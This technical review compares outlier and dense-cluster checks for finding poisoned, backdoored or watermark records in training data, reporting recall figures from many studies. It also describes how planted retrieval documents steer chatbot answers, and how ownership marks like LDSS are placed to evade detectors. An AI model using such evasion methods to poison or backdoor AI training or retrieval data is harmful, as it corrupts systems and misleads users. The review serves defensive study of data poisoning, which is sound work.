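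Setting k very high can also make outliers harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues calculated how far a lone outlier at the end of a single column must be from the genuine records for the average k-nearest-neighbour distance to guarantee its detection. The gap must exceed U + (k − 1)δ/2, where U is the widest gap between neighbouring genuine values and δ is the difference between the widest and narrowest gaps. If genuine gaps range from 0.5 to 1.5, the outlier needs a gap of more than 1.5 at k = 1 and more than 8.5 at k = 15. For a clustered group of outliers, the required gap also grows in proportion to k once k is well above the group's size. Isolation Forest doesn't require the screener to choose k, but its required gap grows with the square of the group's size.

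If the screener can estimate the number of outliers, z, and every genuine cluster has at least 3z records, Jiang and Zhou recommend setting k, the number of nearest neighbours, to 2z. At most z of those neighbours can be outliers, so about half or more must be genuine, however tightly the outliers are packed. They proved that removing the z records with the largest distances keeps the error of a later clustering step within a constant factor of the best possible. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the check will find every outlier.

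The gain in practice was modest. On a set of 4.9 million network records with 45,747 outliers, their rule had a recall of 62%, compared with 52% to 57% for k = 2, 5 and 10. On their other datasets, small and large k gave similar results. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), which tests a different density-based detector, reports that larger neighbourhoods steadily improved the detection of clustered anomalies up to about k = 75, with little gain after that.

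Another approach, suggested by Breunig and colleagues, is to compute LOF for each k in a range and keep each record's highest score. They recommend starting at 10 or more, since smaller values make scores erratic, and ending at the size of the largest group the screener would consider suspicious. In their example with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 records, members of the smallest cluster were strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. Members of the middle cluster became outliers only at k = 45, because until then their neighbourhoods contained only one another and the cluster of 10.

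*Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) describes a similar method that chooses, for each record, the k with the highest score. Distances grow with k, so the score is the logarithm of the distance minus log(k)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In evenly spread data, the number of records within a given radius grows as the radius to the power d, so subtracting log(k)/d cancels the growth in distance. The method measures distances only to records already known to be normal, which stops outliers from masking one another, but a screener without such records loses that protection.

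Large datasets also force a compromise between speed and detecting small planted groups. Comparing every pair among 100,000 records takes about 5 billion distance calculations, and in Ting's tests LOF needed more than two weeks for 567,497 records. Jiang and Zhou processed 5 million records in about 13 seconds, partly by working with a random sample of 70,000. That sample would contain on average 0.17 members of a planted group of twelve. The group would no longer be dense within the sample, so a dense-cluster check limited to the sample would almost certainly miss it.

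### What counts as close

Distances between records depend on the units of the columns. In the lender's table, row 4 (defaulted) is 13.9 from row 1 (also defaulted) and 21.5 from row 5 (repaid). If the lender switches income to dollars but leaves debt in thousands of dollars, income accounts for almost all of the distance, and row 4 becomes closer to row 5 than to row 1.

Screeners usually avoid this by standardising each column, as Jiang and Zhou do, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outliers can distort this step as well. The standard deviation of the eight genuine incomes is $13,600, but adding row A raises it to $46,300. The standardised differences in income between genuine borrowers are then less than a third of what they would be without row A, so an unusual income in the ordinary range is harder to notice.

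The number of columns matters too. Suppose every row in the grid example gains 98 columns of unrelated random values, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These columns add about 196 to the squared distance between any two rows, and that total typically varies by about 28 in either direction. The gap of 3 units adds only 9. If the injected rows also have random values in the new columns, they no longer stand out from the genuine rows or lie close to one another.

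But if the injector copies the same values into all twelve rows, those rows remain 0.1 apart while genuine rows are about 14 apart. Extra columns can therefore hide an outlier that is unusual in only a few columns, but they can also make near-copies much easier to spot.

For images and text, the screener also has to choose the feature space. Two photographs of the same dog, one shifted slightly to the left, can differ in almost every pixel, yet a trained model may represent them almost identically. A small trigger patch changes only a few pixels, so it has little effect on raw distances. Whether patched images form a group in the model's internal representation depends on whether the model has learned to respond to the patch. The same injected images can be scattered in one space and tightly clustered in another, so a result from either check applies only to the space where the screener ran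 it.

### Crowded spots in genuine data

Genuine records also form tight groups. People report round salaries, forms fill blank fields with a default value, and shops reuse the same product photograph. If twelve genuine borrowers each earn $50,000 and owe nothing, the distances between their records are zero, and a dense-cluster check will flag them ahead of injected rows that are 0.1 apart.

Exact copies also break LOF. If a record has at least k duplicates, its average reachability distance is zero and its local density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different locations, which keeps the density finite but makes a hundred identical injected rows look no more crowded than one. A screener who uses this fix should count exact duplicates separately.

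Distances alone can't show why a group is tight. Jiang and Zhou acknowledge this problem when they assume that genuine clusters are large, because a very small cluster might be genuine or might be an adversary's work.

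## How well do the checks catch injected records that were not built to evade them?

Measuring how often the two checks succeed requires tests on realistic data, because small worked examples show only how they can succeed or fail. In most of the tests below, researchers designed the injected records to change a model, with little regard for whether a filter would detect them. Recall ranged from 100% to zero, even though such records should be easy to catch.

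### Poison that lies far from the genuine data

Paudice and colleagues measured how well outlier checks protect a model from optimised attacks, whose records end up far from the genuine data. In their first test, they trained a spam filter on 200 emails from the Spambase dataset and added poisoned ones at injection ratios of up to 20%. Without a check, the filter's error rate rose from 11.2% to 19.5%. When they removed emails that were unusually far from their fifth-nearest neighbour before training, the error rate was 11.4% at every injection ratio from 0 to 20%. They don't report recall, but the constant error rate suggests that the check removed practically all the poisoned emails.

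The check did less well on a second task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Poisoning raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the best detectors brought it back to about 7%. Running the same detectors on clean digits left the error rate at about 3.9%, so the loss of genuine records can't explain the remaining increase, and some poison probably got through. LOF was the best of the five detectors on emails and the worst on digits.

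The detectors measured each record's distance to a separate set of trusted records, so the poisoned records couldn't mask one another. Many screeners don't have a trusted set to compare against.

The checks also did worse when the attacker only changed labels. With 20% of the emails randomly relabelled, the error rate was 18.0% without a check and 14.9% with one. A relabelled email has ordinary contents and looks odd only when compared with other emails that have the same label.

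*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) repeated the comparison on seven datasets, using a similar optimised attack on small neural networks. Poisoned records made up 10% of the training data. The recall and precision figures below are calculated from the paper's error rates, which appear to be shares of all records.

| Dataset | Feature columns | Neighbour distance: recall | Precision | LOF: recall | Precision |
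|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 2 | 89% | 78% | 87% | 75% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 15% | 63% | 50% | 62% |
| Spambase | 57 | 3% | 20% | 25% | 37% |
| Digits, two classes | 784 | 68% | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| Digits, three classes | 784 | 88% | 41% | 84% | 65% |
| Clothing, two classes | 784 | 100% | 72% | 100% | 71% |
| Clothing, three classes | 784 | 86% | 59% | 68% | 66% |

Müller and colleagues blame the weak results on the curse of dimensionality, in which distances become less informative as columns are added. The table only partly supports this. The neighbour-distance check missed most of the injected records in the tables with 30 and 57 columns, but caught most of them in the images, which have 784. Its main fault on images was false alarms, and on the three-class digits it flagged about 14% of the genuine records.

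The two studies also got different results on Spambase. The same kind of check seems to have removed nearly all the poison in 2018 and caught about 3% of it in 2021. The attacks and models differed, but how the data was prepared may matter as much. Paudice and colleagues dropped three columns of word statistics and reduced the others to whether a word appears. Müller and colleagues list all 57 columns, and if they left those on different scales, a few columns could have dominated the distances.

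A simpler filter caught more of the injected records than either detector in the table. It flags a record if at least 60% of its ten nearest neighbours share a label that differs from the record's own. Its average recall across the seven datasets was 82%, against 64% for neighbour distance, 69% for LOF and 78% for the method Müller and colleagues proposed. Their method raised about half as many false alarms as the label filter. The attack starts by giving each record a false label, so checking labels provides more evidence of injection.

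### Backdoor records

A backdoor record is less likely to lie far from the rest, because it only has to contain a trigger. In an early experiment on face recognition, researchers planted photographs with a faint pair of sunglasses blended in. They then averaged all the training photographs and discarded the 5% farthest from that average, which removed none of the planted ones. Differences in pose, lighting or background can probably move a genuine photograph farther from the average than faint sunglasses do.

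Whether a check catches injected records can depend on how rare the trigger's values are. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested an Isolation Forest on a dataset for training malware detectors. The dataset contained 120,000 Windows programs, each described by 2,381 features. They planted a trigger in some of the harmless programs by setting 17 features to chosen values. The poison rate was 1%, and the forest's contamination setting was 2%.

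The checks' recall was 100% when the injected records used values that are rare in genuine programs, 26% when they used values towards the high end of the normal range, and 0.04% when they used values copied from typical harmless programs. Recall for rare values was also 100% on a second dataset, from 2024.

All the poisoned records in one test carried the same trigger values, but subsampling limits masking because each subsample of 256 would contain only two or three of them. Precision can't be much above one half when a detector flags 2% of the records and only 1% are poisoned, even if it catches every poisoned record.

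*CatBack* (2025) presents a backdoor attack on tabular data. Isolation Forest flagged none of the poisoned rows in a table of census records or in a much larger table of forest types, but it flagged 520 of the 25,528 genuine rows in the first and 9,296 genuine rows in the second. DBSCAN flagged 14,204 of the genuine census rows, more than half of them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, never exceeded 0.02.

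Outlier scores can work better on backdoored images if the screener measures distances in a trained model's internal representation and compares each image with its neighbours rather than with an overall average. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested several such scores on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Two of them, one a simplified form of LOF, detected poisoned images fairly well until those images made up 5% of the data. They could also handle higher shares when each image was compared with more neighbours, just as a larger k exposed the twelve planted rows beside the grid.

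Another score in that study estimates how many dimensions the data around a record seem to fill. When 10% of the data was poisoned, its AUC fell to 0.0, so every poisoned image ranked as more normal than every clean one. Reversing the ranking would have separated them perfectly, but a screener who doesn't know the poisoned share wouldn't know which end of the ranking to discard. Such high shares are unlikely in data gathered from the web. The study cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset costs about $10, and 0.1% about $10,000.

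### Poison packed around a class mean

Beta Poisoning, an attack that lowers the accuracy of simple classifiers, produces records that lie very close together. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) explain why in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. The attack makes each record by blending several genuine records from one class, adjusting the blend until it is as typical of that class as possible, and labelling the result as the other class. Blending works much like averaging, and the most typical point in a class is usually near its mean, so the records end up in almost the same place.

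In the lender's table, the attack would add a batch of rows labelled "defaulted", all with an income of about $61,000 and a debt of about $12,000, which are typical values for borrowers who repaid. An outlier check that ignores labels would have no basis for flagging them.

Gulciftci and Gursoy propose four tests:

- The neighbour-distance test flags a record if its average distance to the nearest 10% of records is below a threshold. It ignores labels, so it is a pure dense-cluster check.
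- The neighbour-label test finds the most common label among the nearest 10% of records and again among the nearest 20%, and flags the record if the two differ. A poisoned record's closest neighbours are mostly other poisoned records, while those a little farther out are genuine and have the opposite label.
- The mean-distance test takes the records with one label and flags any that lie within a set distance of the other class's mean.
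- The clustering test uses the same distances to the mean but sorts them into groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each value to the nearest of several group averages. It then flags the group closest to the mean.

They ran the tests at a poison rate of 20% on two pairs of image classes, 4s and 6s from MNIST (handwritten digits) and aeroplanes and ships from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They also ran a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a more varied set of photographs. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

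| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.966 |
| Neighbour labels | 0.545, 1.000 | 0.619, 0.980 | 0.393, 0.950 |
| Mean distance | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.983, 0.983 |
| Clustering | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.952, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.983 |

The neighbour-label test has low precision because many genuine records near the boundary between two classes also have one majority label among their closest neighbours and a different one among those farther out.

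The perfect scores are a best case, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave each test its highest accuracy, which requires knowing which records are poisoned. The neighbour-distance test was perfect with a threshold between 3 and 5. Below 3, both precision and recall fell sharply, and above 5 the test began to flag genuine records. A real screener would have to guess the threshold. Gulciftci and Gursoy expect the test to perform poorly where genuine records are themselves densely packed. The mean-distance and clustering tests also require the screener to know which class the attacker is imitating.

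The high poison rate also helped detection, because all of a poisoned record's nearest 10% of records could be poisoned too. If the attacker had injected only 2%, most of those neighbours would have been genuine and the average distance would have been larger. The experiments did not include an attack designed to evade the tests, which was left to future work.

### Filters built on DBSCAN

DBSCAN can serve as either kind of check, depending on how the screener uses its output. Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, used it mainly to remove outliers. Their intrusion detector learns normal server activity from records of the requests programs make to the operating system. An attacker can corrupt it by adding records of real attacks to the supposedly normal training data.

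The filter runs DBSCAN on the training data and counts the clusters. If there is only one, it deletes every record outside that cluster. If there are more, it raises an alarm and leaves the decision to a human expert. With the chosen settings, a record needs 100 neighbours within the radius to start a cluster, so a smaller batch of attack records far from normal activity would count as noise and be deleted. A larger batch could form its own cluster and set off the alarm.

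Zhang and colleagues tested injection ratios from 5% to 20%. Poisoning lowered the detector's accuracy to as little as 50%, no better than guessing on their balanced test set. Filtering restored it almost to its original level, in one case to 84%, compared with 85% before the attack. They report the detector's accuracy but not the filter's recall. Two of the six distance formulas they compared did not work well.

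For backdoored image classifiers, finding a separate cluster isn't enough. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, point out that genuine classes also split into several clusters. Their method therefore has two stages:

1. Train the model on the suspect data, take its internal representation of each image, compress that to two dimensions, and run DBSCAN separately on each class.
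2. For each cluster, calculate how its average differs from the average of a few clean images of the same class. Add that difference to the representations of clean images from other classes. If the model now assigns most of them to the suspect class, the difference probably contains the trigger, so flag the whole cluster.

In tests on MNIST with a small square of pixels as the trigger, the method caught 90.8% of the poisoned images when they made up 2.5% of the class they were planted in, and 99.9% at about 10%. It still caught all of them at 55%, when they outnumbered the genuine images.

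An older method uses k-means to split each class into two groups and flags the smaller one as suspect. In the same test, its AUC was 0.997 when 26% of the class was poisoned, but at 2.5% it was 0.563, little better than guessing. At 55% it was 0.001, because the smaller group was now the genuine one.

Guo and colleagues set their threshold to flag about 5% of clean images, so when poison is rare, most of the flagged images are clean. MNIST has about 60,000 training images in ten classes, so poisoning 2.5% of one class takes about 150 images. The method would catch about 140 of these, but it would also flag about 3,000 clean images across the ten classes, for a precision of about 4%.

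### Fake profiles and planted documents

Some injectors need many similar records for their attack to work, so closeness between records is a natural signal. Online shops and streaming services recommend products by comparing users' ratings, and a seller can push a product up the rankings by creating fake user profiles, which is known as shilling. The seller rates the promoted product the same way in every profile and rates other items to make the profiles look like those of real users.

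According to *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024), those other ratings also tend to be alike, because attackers produce the profiles in groups and varying them would take more work. It proposes flagging profiles that correlate strongly with many others. The threshold has to be very high, since genuine users with similar tastes also correlate. An attacker who puts in more work can weaken this correlation. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* that a coordinated group of AI agents made typical detectors less effective.

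Planted documents bunch together for a similar reason. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the language model with the question. An attacker who wants a particular false answer often plants several documents aimed at the same question, so that the search returns more than one. The model isn't trained on these documents, but whoever screens them faces the same problem.

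Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, looked at 2.68 million genuine documents to which they had added 500 planted ones, five for each of 100 questions. The planted documents amounted to less than 0.02% of the collection, yet each set of five formed a tight cluster. Their detector looks for such clusters in three steps:

1. Convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and link it to its k most similar documents.
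2. Take a sample of the links, calculate the mean and standard deviation of their similarity, and delete every link that isn't well above the mean.
3. Flag any group of three or more documents that are all still linked to one another.

The second step is needed because some genuine documents are also closely linked, and the detector flagged too many of them without it. In a test on the HotpotQA collection, removing the flagged documents cut an attack's success rate from 97% to 6%. A small injection ratio doesn't help the attacker much, because the detector looks for close links between individual documents, and a group of three is enough to trigger it.

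One or two planted documents can't form such a group. *TrustRAG* (2025) explicitly addresses this case. Its filter uses k-means to split the documents retrieved for each question into two groups, and treats a dense group as suspicious. If there is only one planted document, the filter is designed to let it through with the genuine ones. A second stage then uses both the documents and the language model's own knowledge to reach an answer.

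### Choosing a check for each kind of injection

An outlier check works better when the injector gains from using extreme or rare values, as in attacks that aim only to raise a simple model's error rate and in backdoors with rare trigger values. It is most reliable when the screener can measure distances from some trusted records. A dense-cluster check suits injections that depend on repetition, such as fake profiles, sets of planted documents and blends of records from one class. It can work at very low injection ratios if the screener looks for small enough groups and genuine records rarely form equally tight ones.

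Neither check is well suited to catching relabelled genuine records, or backdoor records whose trigger values are common in genuine data. For relabelled records, comparing each record's label with its neighbours' labels is more promising than using distance alone. For backdoors, the best results came from measuring distances inside a trained model, but Guo and colleagues still needed a few clean images to tell a poisoned cluster from a genuine one.

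## How can an owner's injected records pass both checks?

An owner can hide injected records from both checks by placing them in gaps inside the data, where there are no genuine records. Records in such a gap aren't far from the genuine ones, and if the gap is large enough, they can also be spread out. Wu and colleagues based their ownership mark for tables, Local Distribution Shifting Synthesis (LDSS), on this idea.

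The lender's eight genuine rows leave a gap around an income of $52,000 and a debt of $24,000, where the nearest borrower is 12 away. Suppose the lender adds three rows there:

| Row | Income ($ thousand) | Debt ($ thousand) | Label | Distance to nearest other row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 48 | 22 | defaulted | 7.1 |
| F | 55 | 21 | defaulted | 7.1 |
| G | 52 | 28 | defaulted | 7.2 |

Genuine borrowers' nearest neighbours are between 5.7 and 8.1 away, so these distances look ordinary. The new rows still change a model's answers. For an applicant in the middle of the gap, the three nearest genuine rows are rows 4, 5 and 7, and their majority label is "repaid". Once the lender adds rows E, F and G, they become the three nearest, and the answer becomes "defaulted".

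Real tables have many columns, often without numbers, so an owner can't find gaps by looking at a graph. LDSS automates the search.

### Turning rows into points

Before it can look for gaps, LDSS needs a way to measure distance between rows that mix numbers and categories. Giving each category its own column would scatter the records too thinly for a gap to have clear neighbours. LDSS instead describes each record by its distance from a few reference records, called pivots:

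1. Sort the values of each numeric column into k + 1 bins, numbered from 0 to k.
2. Turn each record into a set with k elements per column. Two records with the same category share all k elements for that column, and two with different categories share none. In a numeric column, records whose bins are two apart share k − 2 elements.
3. Build m pivots out of the most common values in each column.
4. Measure the record's Jaccard distance to each pivot. This is 1 minus the number of elements the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct elements in both sets together.

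With d columns, each set has dk elements, so two sets that share l elements are 1 − l/(2dk − l) apart.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a table of pets. It has five columns (sex, species, colour, country and age), and k is 2, so each pet becomes a set of ten elements. One pet is a male cat with colour code W and country code C, in the oldest age bin. The first pivot is a female cat with colour W and country A, in the youngest bin. The two cats share a species and a colour, and therefore 4 of their 16 distinct elements, so the distance between them is 0.75. The second pivot is a male dog with colour B and country C, in the oldest bin. The dog and the male cat share 6 of their 14 distinct elements, so their distance is about 0.57. The male cat therefore becomes the point (0.75, 0.57).

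In the experiments, k and m were both 10, so each record became a point in ten dimensions. Randomly chosen records would make worse pivots, because a record with rare values is far from almost all the others, and its distances to them do little to distinguish them.

### Finding gaps that are large but not remote

An empty ball is a region around a chosen centre that contains no genuine record. Its radius is the distance from the centre to the nearest genuine record. LDSS starts from 500 randomly chosen genuine records, where the radius is zero, and moves each centre in search of more room:

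1. Shift the centre by a random amount, scaled to the spread of the data in each dimension.
2. Accept the new position only if its radius is larger and an Isolation Forest trained on the genuine data doesn't flag it as an outlier. Otherwise, try another shift.
3. When every centre has moved, reduce the maximum shift by a fifth and repeat. Stop when it falls below 1% of its original size, which takes 21 rounds.

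The Isolation Forest test is meant to keep outlier checks from flagging the injected records. Without it, the centres would drift outside the data, where there is the most room. In the lender's table, a centre at an income of $120,000 and a debt of $60,000 would have a radius of about 70, but a row there would stand out as much as row A.

The owner prefers a ball with a large radius because it lets them spread the injected records further apart, which helps the records pass dense-cluster checks.

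### Filling the balls

LDSS uses only a few of the 500 balls, ten in the main experiments. For each candidate ball, it counts the labels of the h genuine records nearest the centre, where h is the number of records it will inject into each ball. It picks the balls where the most common class outnumbers the rarest by the largest margin, then fills each with h new records labelled as that ball's rarest class.

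Suppose the 100 genuine records nearest a centre are 90 repayers and 10 defaulters. Adding 100 records labelled "defaulted" gives defaulters a majority of 110 to 90. A model trained on the marked table will probably predict "defaulted" in that region, while a model trained on the original table will predict "repaid".

The new records must also become ordinary table rows. LDSS chooses one value for each column so that the row's distances from the ten pivots are as close as possible to the required ones. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items whose weights add up to a target. All the values come from the genuine table, so an injected row never contains a value unknown in its column. This avoids the most obvious form of the weakness that exposed the malware triggers with rare values. However, the procedure only matches distances, so it could give a census record a combination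 of values that no real person has.

Injecting many records of locally rare classes can shift the table's overall class balance, and a thief who roughly knows the true balance might notice. The owner can restore it by adding slightly altered copies of genuine records, in which numeric values move by about 5% of the column's range and each categorical value has about a 20% chance of changing. This can take many copies. If a table has 600 repayers and 400 defaulters, and the owner injects 100 defaulters, restoring the 60:40 balance takes another 150 repayers.

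### Querying a suspect model

To test a suspect model, the owner generates new records in the same ten balls and counts how often the model gives them the planted label. Reusing the injected records would be riskier, because the thief also has them and could program the model to answer those exact queries differently.

The share of planted answers should be close to 0 for a model trained on the original table, or on similar data from elsewhere, and close to 1 for a model trained on the marked table. Wu and colleagues suggest a threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, preferably towards the high end to avoid false accusations.

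### Results on five tables

Wu and colleagues tested LDSS on three sets of US census records (Adult, Vermont and Arizona), a table of forest types (Covertype) and a list of place names (GeoNames). They trained seven types of classifier, from decision trees to small neural networks. Each initial run trained on only one eleventh of a dataset, with an injection ratio of 10%, so in Adult they added about 440 injected records to about 4,440 genuine ones.

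Wu and colleagues compared LDSS with two simpler marks. FLIP gives random labels to randomly chosen records. FLIPNN picks ten records at random and assigns the rarest label in each one's area to its h nearest neighbours. The first version of their paper lists the number of injected records per ball. The last three columns of the table below give the average and the largest change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

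| Dataset | Records | Injected per ball | FLIP | FLIPNN | LDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 44 | 0.64, 1.33 | 2.69, 6.39 | 0.77, 2.00 |
| Vermont | 129,816 | 118 | 0.59, 1.24 | 3.61, 9.37 | 1.08, 2.30 |
| Arizona | 203,353 | 185 | 0.53, 1.61 | 3.99, 9.18 | 1.37, 3.68 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 528 | 0.37, 0.77 | 3.89, 6.47 | 1.87, 4.57 |
| GeoNames | 1,891,513 | 1,720 | 0.05, 0.13 | 1.98, 4.83 | 0.81, 2.56 |

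FLIP affected test accuracy least, but it marked the data poorly because random labels scattered through a table form no pattern that a simple model can learn. Most models gave similar answers whether or not they were trained on those labels. FLIPNN worked well only on nearest-neighbour models, which copy the labels of nearby records. LDSS produced a clear difference in answers for every type of model on every dataset.

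An extension to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, also beat the two baselines, though the gap between marked and unmarked models was smaller and varied more.

Generating the records took an owner little time, half an hour for Adult and up to two hours for GeoNames. The loss of accuracy is a more serious concern because it also affects honest users of the marked table. In the worst case accuracy fell by 4.57 points, which could matter in medicine or lending.

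### How many balls?

At a fixed injection ratio, using fewer balls puts more records in each. In the Adult dataset, a single ball would hold all of the roughly 440 injected records, while twenty balls would hold about 22 each. Packing the records together more strongly affects what the model learns in that region, but it also makes a dense-cluster check more likely to find them.

Wu and colleagues varied the number of balls from 1 to 20 on the Adult and Arizona datasets. With 1, 2 or 5 balls, injected records were closer to their nearest neighbours than genuine records were to theirs. With more balls, the distances grew but the planted answers became less reliable, and ten was the best compromise. They suggest that an owner who injects a smaller share of records can use fewer balls, because there are fewer records to divide among them.

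### Did the checks find the records?

Wu and colleagues measured distances from records to their 1st, 4th, 7th and 10th nearest neighbours. The distances for LDSS records were similar to or larger than those for genuine records, so a dense-cluster check would have been unlikely to flag them. FLIP and FLIPNN records had much smaller distances, so a thief could have picked them out.

The comparison with the baselines may make LDSS look better than it is. Changing a record's label doesn't move the record, so its distances should stay exactly the same. The small distances suggest the experimenters added relabelled copies next to the originals. An owner who relabelled records in place would avoid these small distances but would corrupt genuine data.

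The outlier check did better. With contamination set to 0.1, an Isolation Forest flagged up to about 60% of the injected records, with the highest rates on Covertype and GeoNames. Flagging records at random would have caught 10%, so the LDSS records were clearly unusual by the forest's measure, even though the centres of their balls had passed a similar forest during the design. Two likely reasons are that the earlier forest flagged only 5% of records and that it tested only the centre of each ball, while the records inside could lie further out.

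It flagged fewer of the FLIP and FLIPNN records. Wu and colleagues had warned that outlier detection can expose randomly flipped labels, but it can do so only if the detector takes labels into account.

Wu and colleagues count the padding, which consists of altered copies of genuine records, as part of the injected set, and these copies should look normal. If the published percentages include the padding, the flagged share of the records that carry the mark is higher.

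### Would the mark survive removal?

Wu and colleagues argue that a thief who removed the flagged records would also lose many genuine ones, which would make the model less accurate. They don't report retraining any models after removal, so they give no direct measurement of how much accuracy would fall or whether the mark would survive.

Their dilution tests offer some indirect evidence. Mixing in nine more parts of genuine data lowered the injection ratio from 10% to 1%, yet almost all the models still gave clearly different answers in the marked regions. Removing 60% of the injected records would leave a ratio of about 4%, still above 1%, so those differences would probably remain.

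But dilution leaves all ten balls in place, whereas a detector might remove every record from the most remote ones. If it emptied six balls and left four untouched, the model would give the planted label to only about 40% of the owner's queries, which is the bottom of the suggested range of thresholds.

A thief could also combine the two methods. In the diluted tables, the Isolation Forest flagged up to 85% of injected records at contamination 0.1 on four of the five datasets, along with a far larger number of genuine records. That would leave about 66 injected records in a table like Adult, or fewer than seven per ball. Wu and colleagues consider this attack unlikely because the thief would need several similar sources of data, though a large company might have them.

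### Checks that nobody tried on LDSS

Passing a detector from the same family as the one used in the design is weaker evidence of stealth than passing a different one. The search looks for empty balls and rejects only those the forest flags, so it may well favour the forest's ghost regions, which are empty but get ordinary scores. A tilted or rotated forest might be better at detecting records there, and LOF and DBSCAN could also give different results. Wu and colleagues don't report testing any of these detectors.

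They also stopped at the 10th nearest neighbour, while each ball held between 44 and 1,720 injected records. A larger k might expose the injected records, as it did the twelve planted rows beside the grid. On Adult, a thief could set k to 100, so that the distance measured from each injected record extends past the 43 others in its ball to genuine records outside. Success would depend on whether genuine records in sparse areas have similar distances.

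Labels may be a better clue to which records were injected. Wu and colleagues assume that the thief knows the overall class balance and the range of each column, but not how classes are distributed within any region. But the thief has the whole marked table, which is mostly genuine, and can estimate those local distributions from it.

Each ball is designed to make the locally rarest class the majority, so the most common label should change with distance from the centre. Gulciftci and Gursoy's neighbour-label test looks for this kind of change, but a thief would have to run it on much smaller neighbourhoods, because each LDSS ball contains only about 1% of the table. False alarms would also be a problem, since genuine classes form small pockets too. A simpler filter that compares each record with its ten nearest neighbours would probably miss most of the injected records, because those neighbours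 would usually carry the same planted label.

Extra data from the same population could be more useful for finding the balls than for diluting them. LDSS relies on the balls staying nearly empty in fresh data, so a region that is well populated in the stolen table but almost empty in another sample is a good candidate for a planted ball.

A thief could also train a neural network on the table and look for records with unusual internal representations. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) tried this with spectral signatures, a method that scores each record by how strongly its representation aligns with the direction in which the representations vary most. On TabNet, a neural network for tables, poisoned and clean records had notably different scores. But the poisoned records contained a backdoor trigger, and LDSS has no single trigger shared by all its records, so the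 method may not work as well on it.

Independent tests of LDSS are hard to find. As of August 2026, a citation index of the main database conferences listed no papers citing Wu and colleagues, but the index doesn't cover papers published elsewhere.

### Marks spread across the whole table

Later methods for marking tables mostly avoid injecting a separate batch of records. If the signal is spread across many or all rows, a screener has no small group to find and delete.

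*TableMark* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for companies that sell synthetic versions of their data. Each buyer's table contains a different 32-bit code, so the seller can trace a leaked copy. The seller divides the original data into 256 clusters and uses a secret key to arrange 64 of them into 32 pairs. Each pair stores one bit, according to which of its two clusters is larger. The seller then generates a table with the cluster sizes that the buyer's code requires. The mark is in these sizes rather than in any individual row, so reading it only requires counting the rows in each cluster.

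They compared this with three other marks:

- *TabularMark* (2024) changes selected cells by amounts drawn from one half of the possible changes, then uses a statistical test to see whether a suspect table has too many changes from that half.
- FreqyWM adjusts the sizes of groups of rows until they satisfy chosen arithmetic relations, such as leaving the same remainder when divided by a certain number.
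- TabWak hides the code in the random noise from which a generative model produces each row.

The table below shows how often each method identified the right buyer on the Beijing dataset. In guided deletion, the attacker clusters the rows of the marked table, works out which clusters probably carry the code, and deletes rows from half of them. In regeneration, the attacker trains a new generative model on the marked table and uses it to produce a new table.

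| Mark | No attack | Random deletion of 5% of rows | Guided deletion of 5% of rows | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| *TabularMark* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| FreqyWM | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TabWak | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

TabWak failed even without an attack because Xia and colleagues extended it to store 32 bits, and recovering the noise produced too many errors.

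The guided deletion is the closest of these attacks to a screener's search, but it deletes only 5% of the rows, and the attacker didn't use an outlier or dense-cluster check to choose them. *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) tests ten attacks on another mark, including the deletion of rows, columns and cells, but doesn't list removal guided by a detector either. Under three strong attacks, this spread-out mark needed only 300 rows for perfect detection in ten of fifteen cases, and fewer than 500 in the rest. A thief would have to delete most of a large table to leave too few rows for detection.

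### Regenerating the table

A thief who regenerates the table doesn't need to find the marked records. Xia and colleagues didn't expect their mark to survive regeneration, but they argue that the attack ruins the data for resale. By their measures, regeneration worsened the table's errors by more than 30% on every dataset.

The damage looks smaller for a thief who only wants to train a model. On the three classification datasets, models trained on the marked tables had AUCs 0.008 to 0.017 lower than models trained on the original data, and regeneration widened that gap by another 0.004 to 0.012. On the Beijing dataset, where the task was to predict a number, regeneration roughly doubled the gap in error.

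*RaMark* treats regeneration as a realistic threat and argues that earlier marks fail because generative models learn to reproduce a table's overall patterns, not its individual rows. A mark that depends on particular rows, or on how the owner selected them, therefore tends to vanish. *MUSE* (2025), for instance, embeds its mark by generating several candidate rows and choosing among them, but a model trained on the chosen rows doesn't learn the rule used to choose them.

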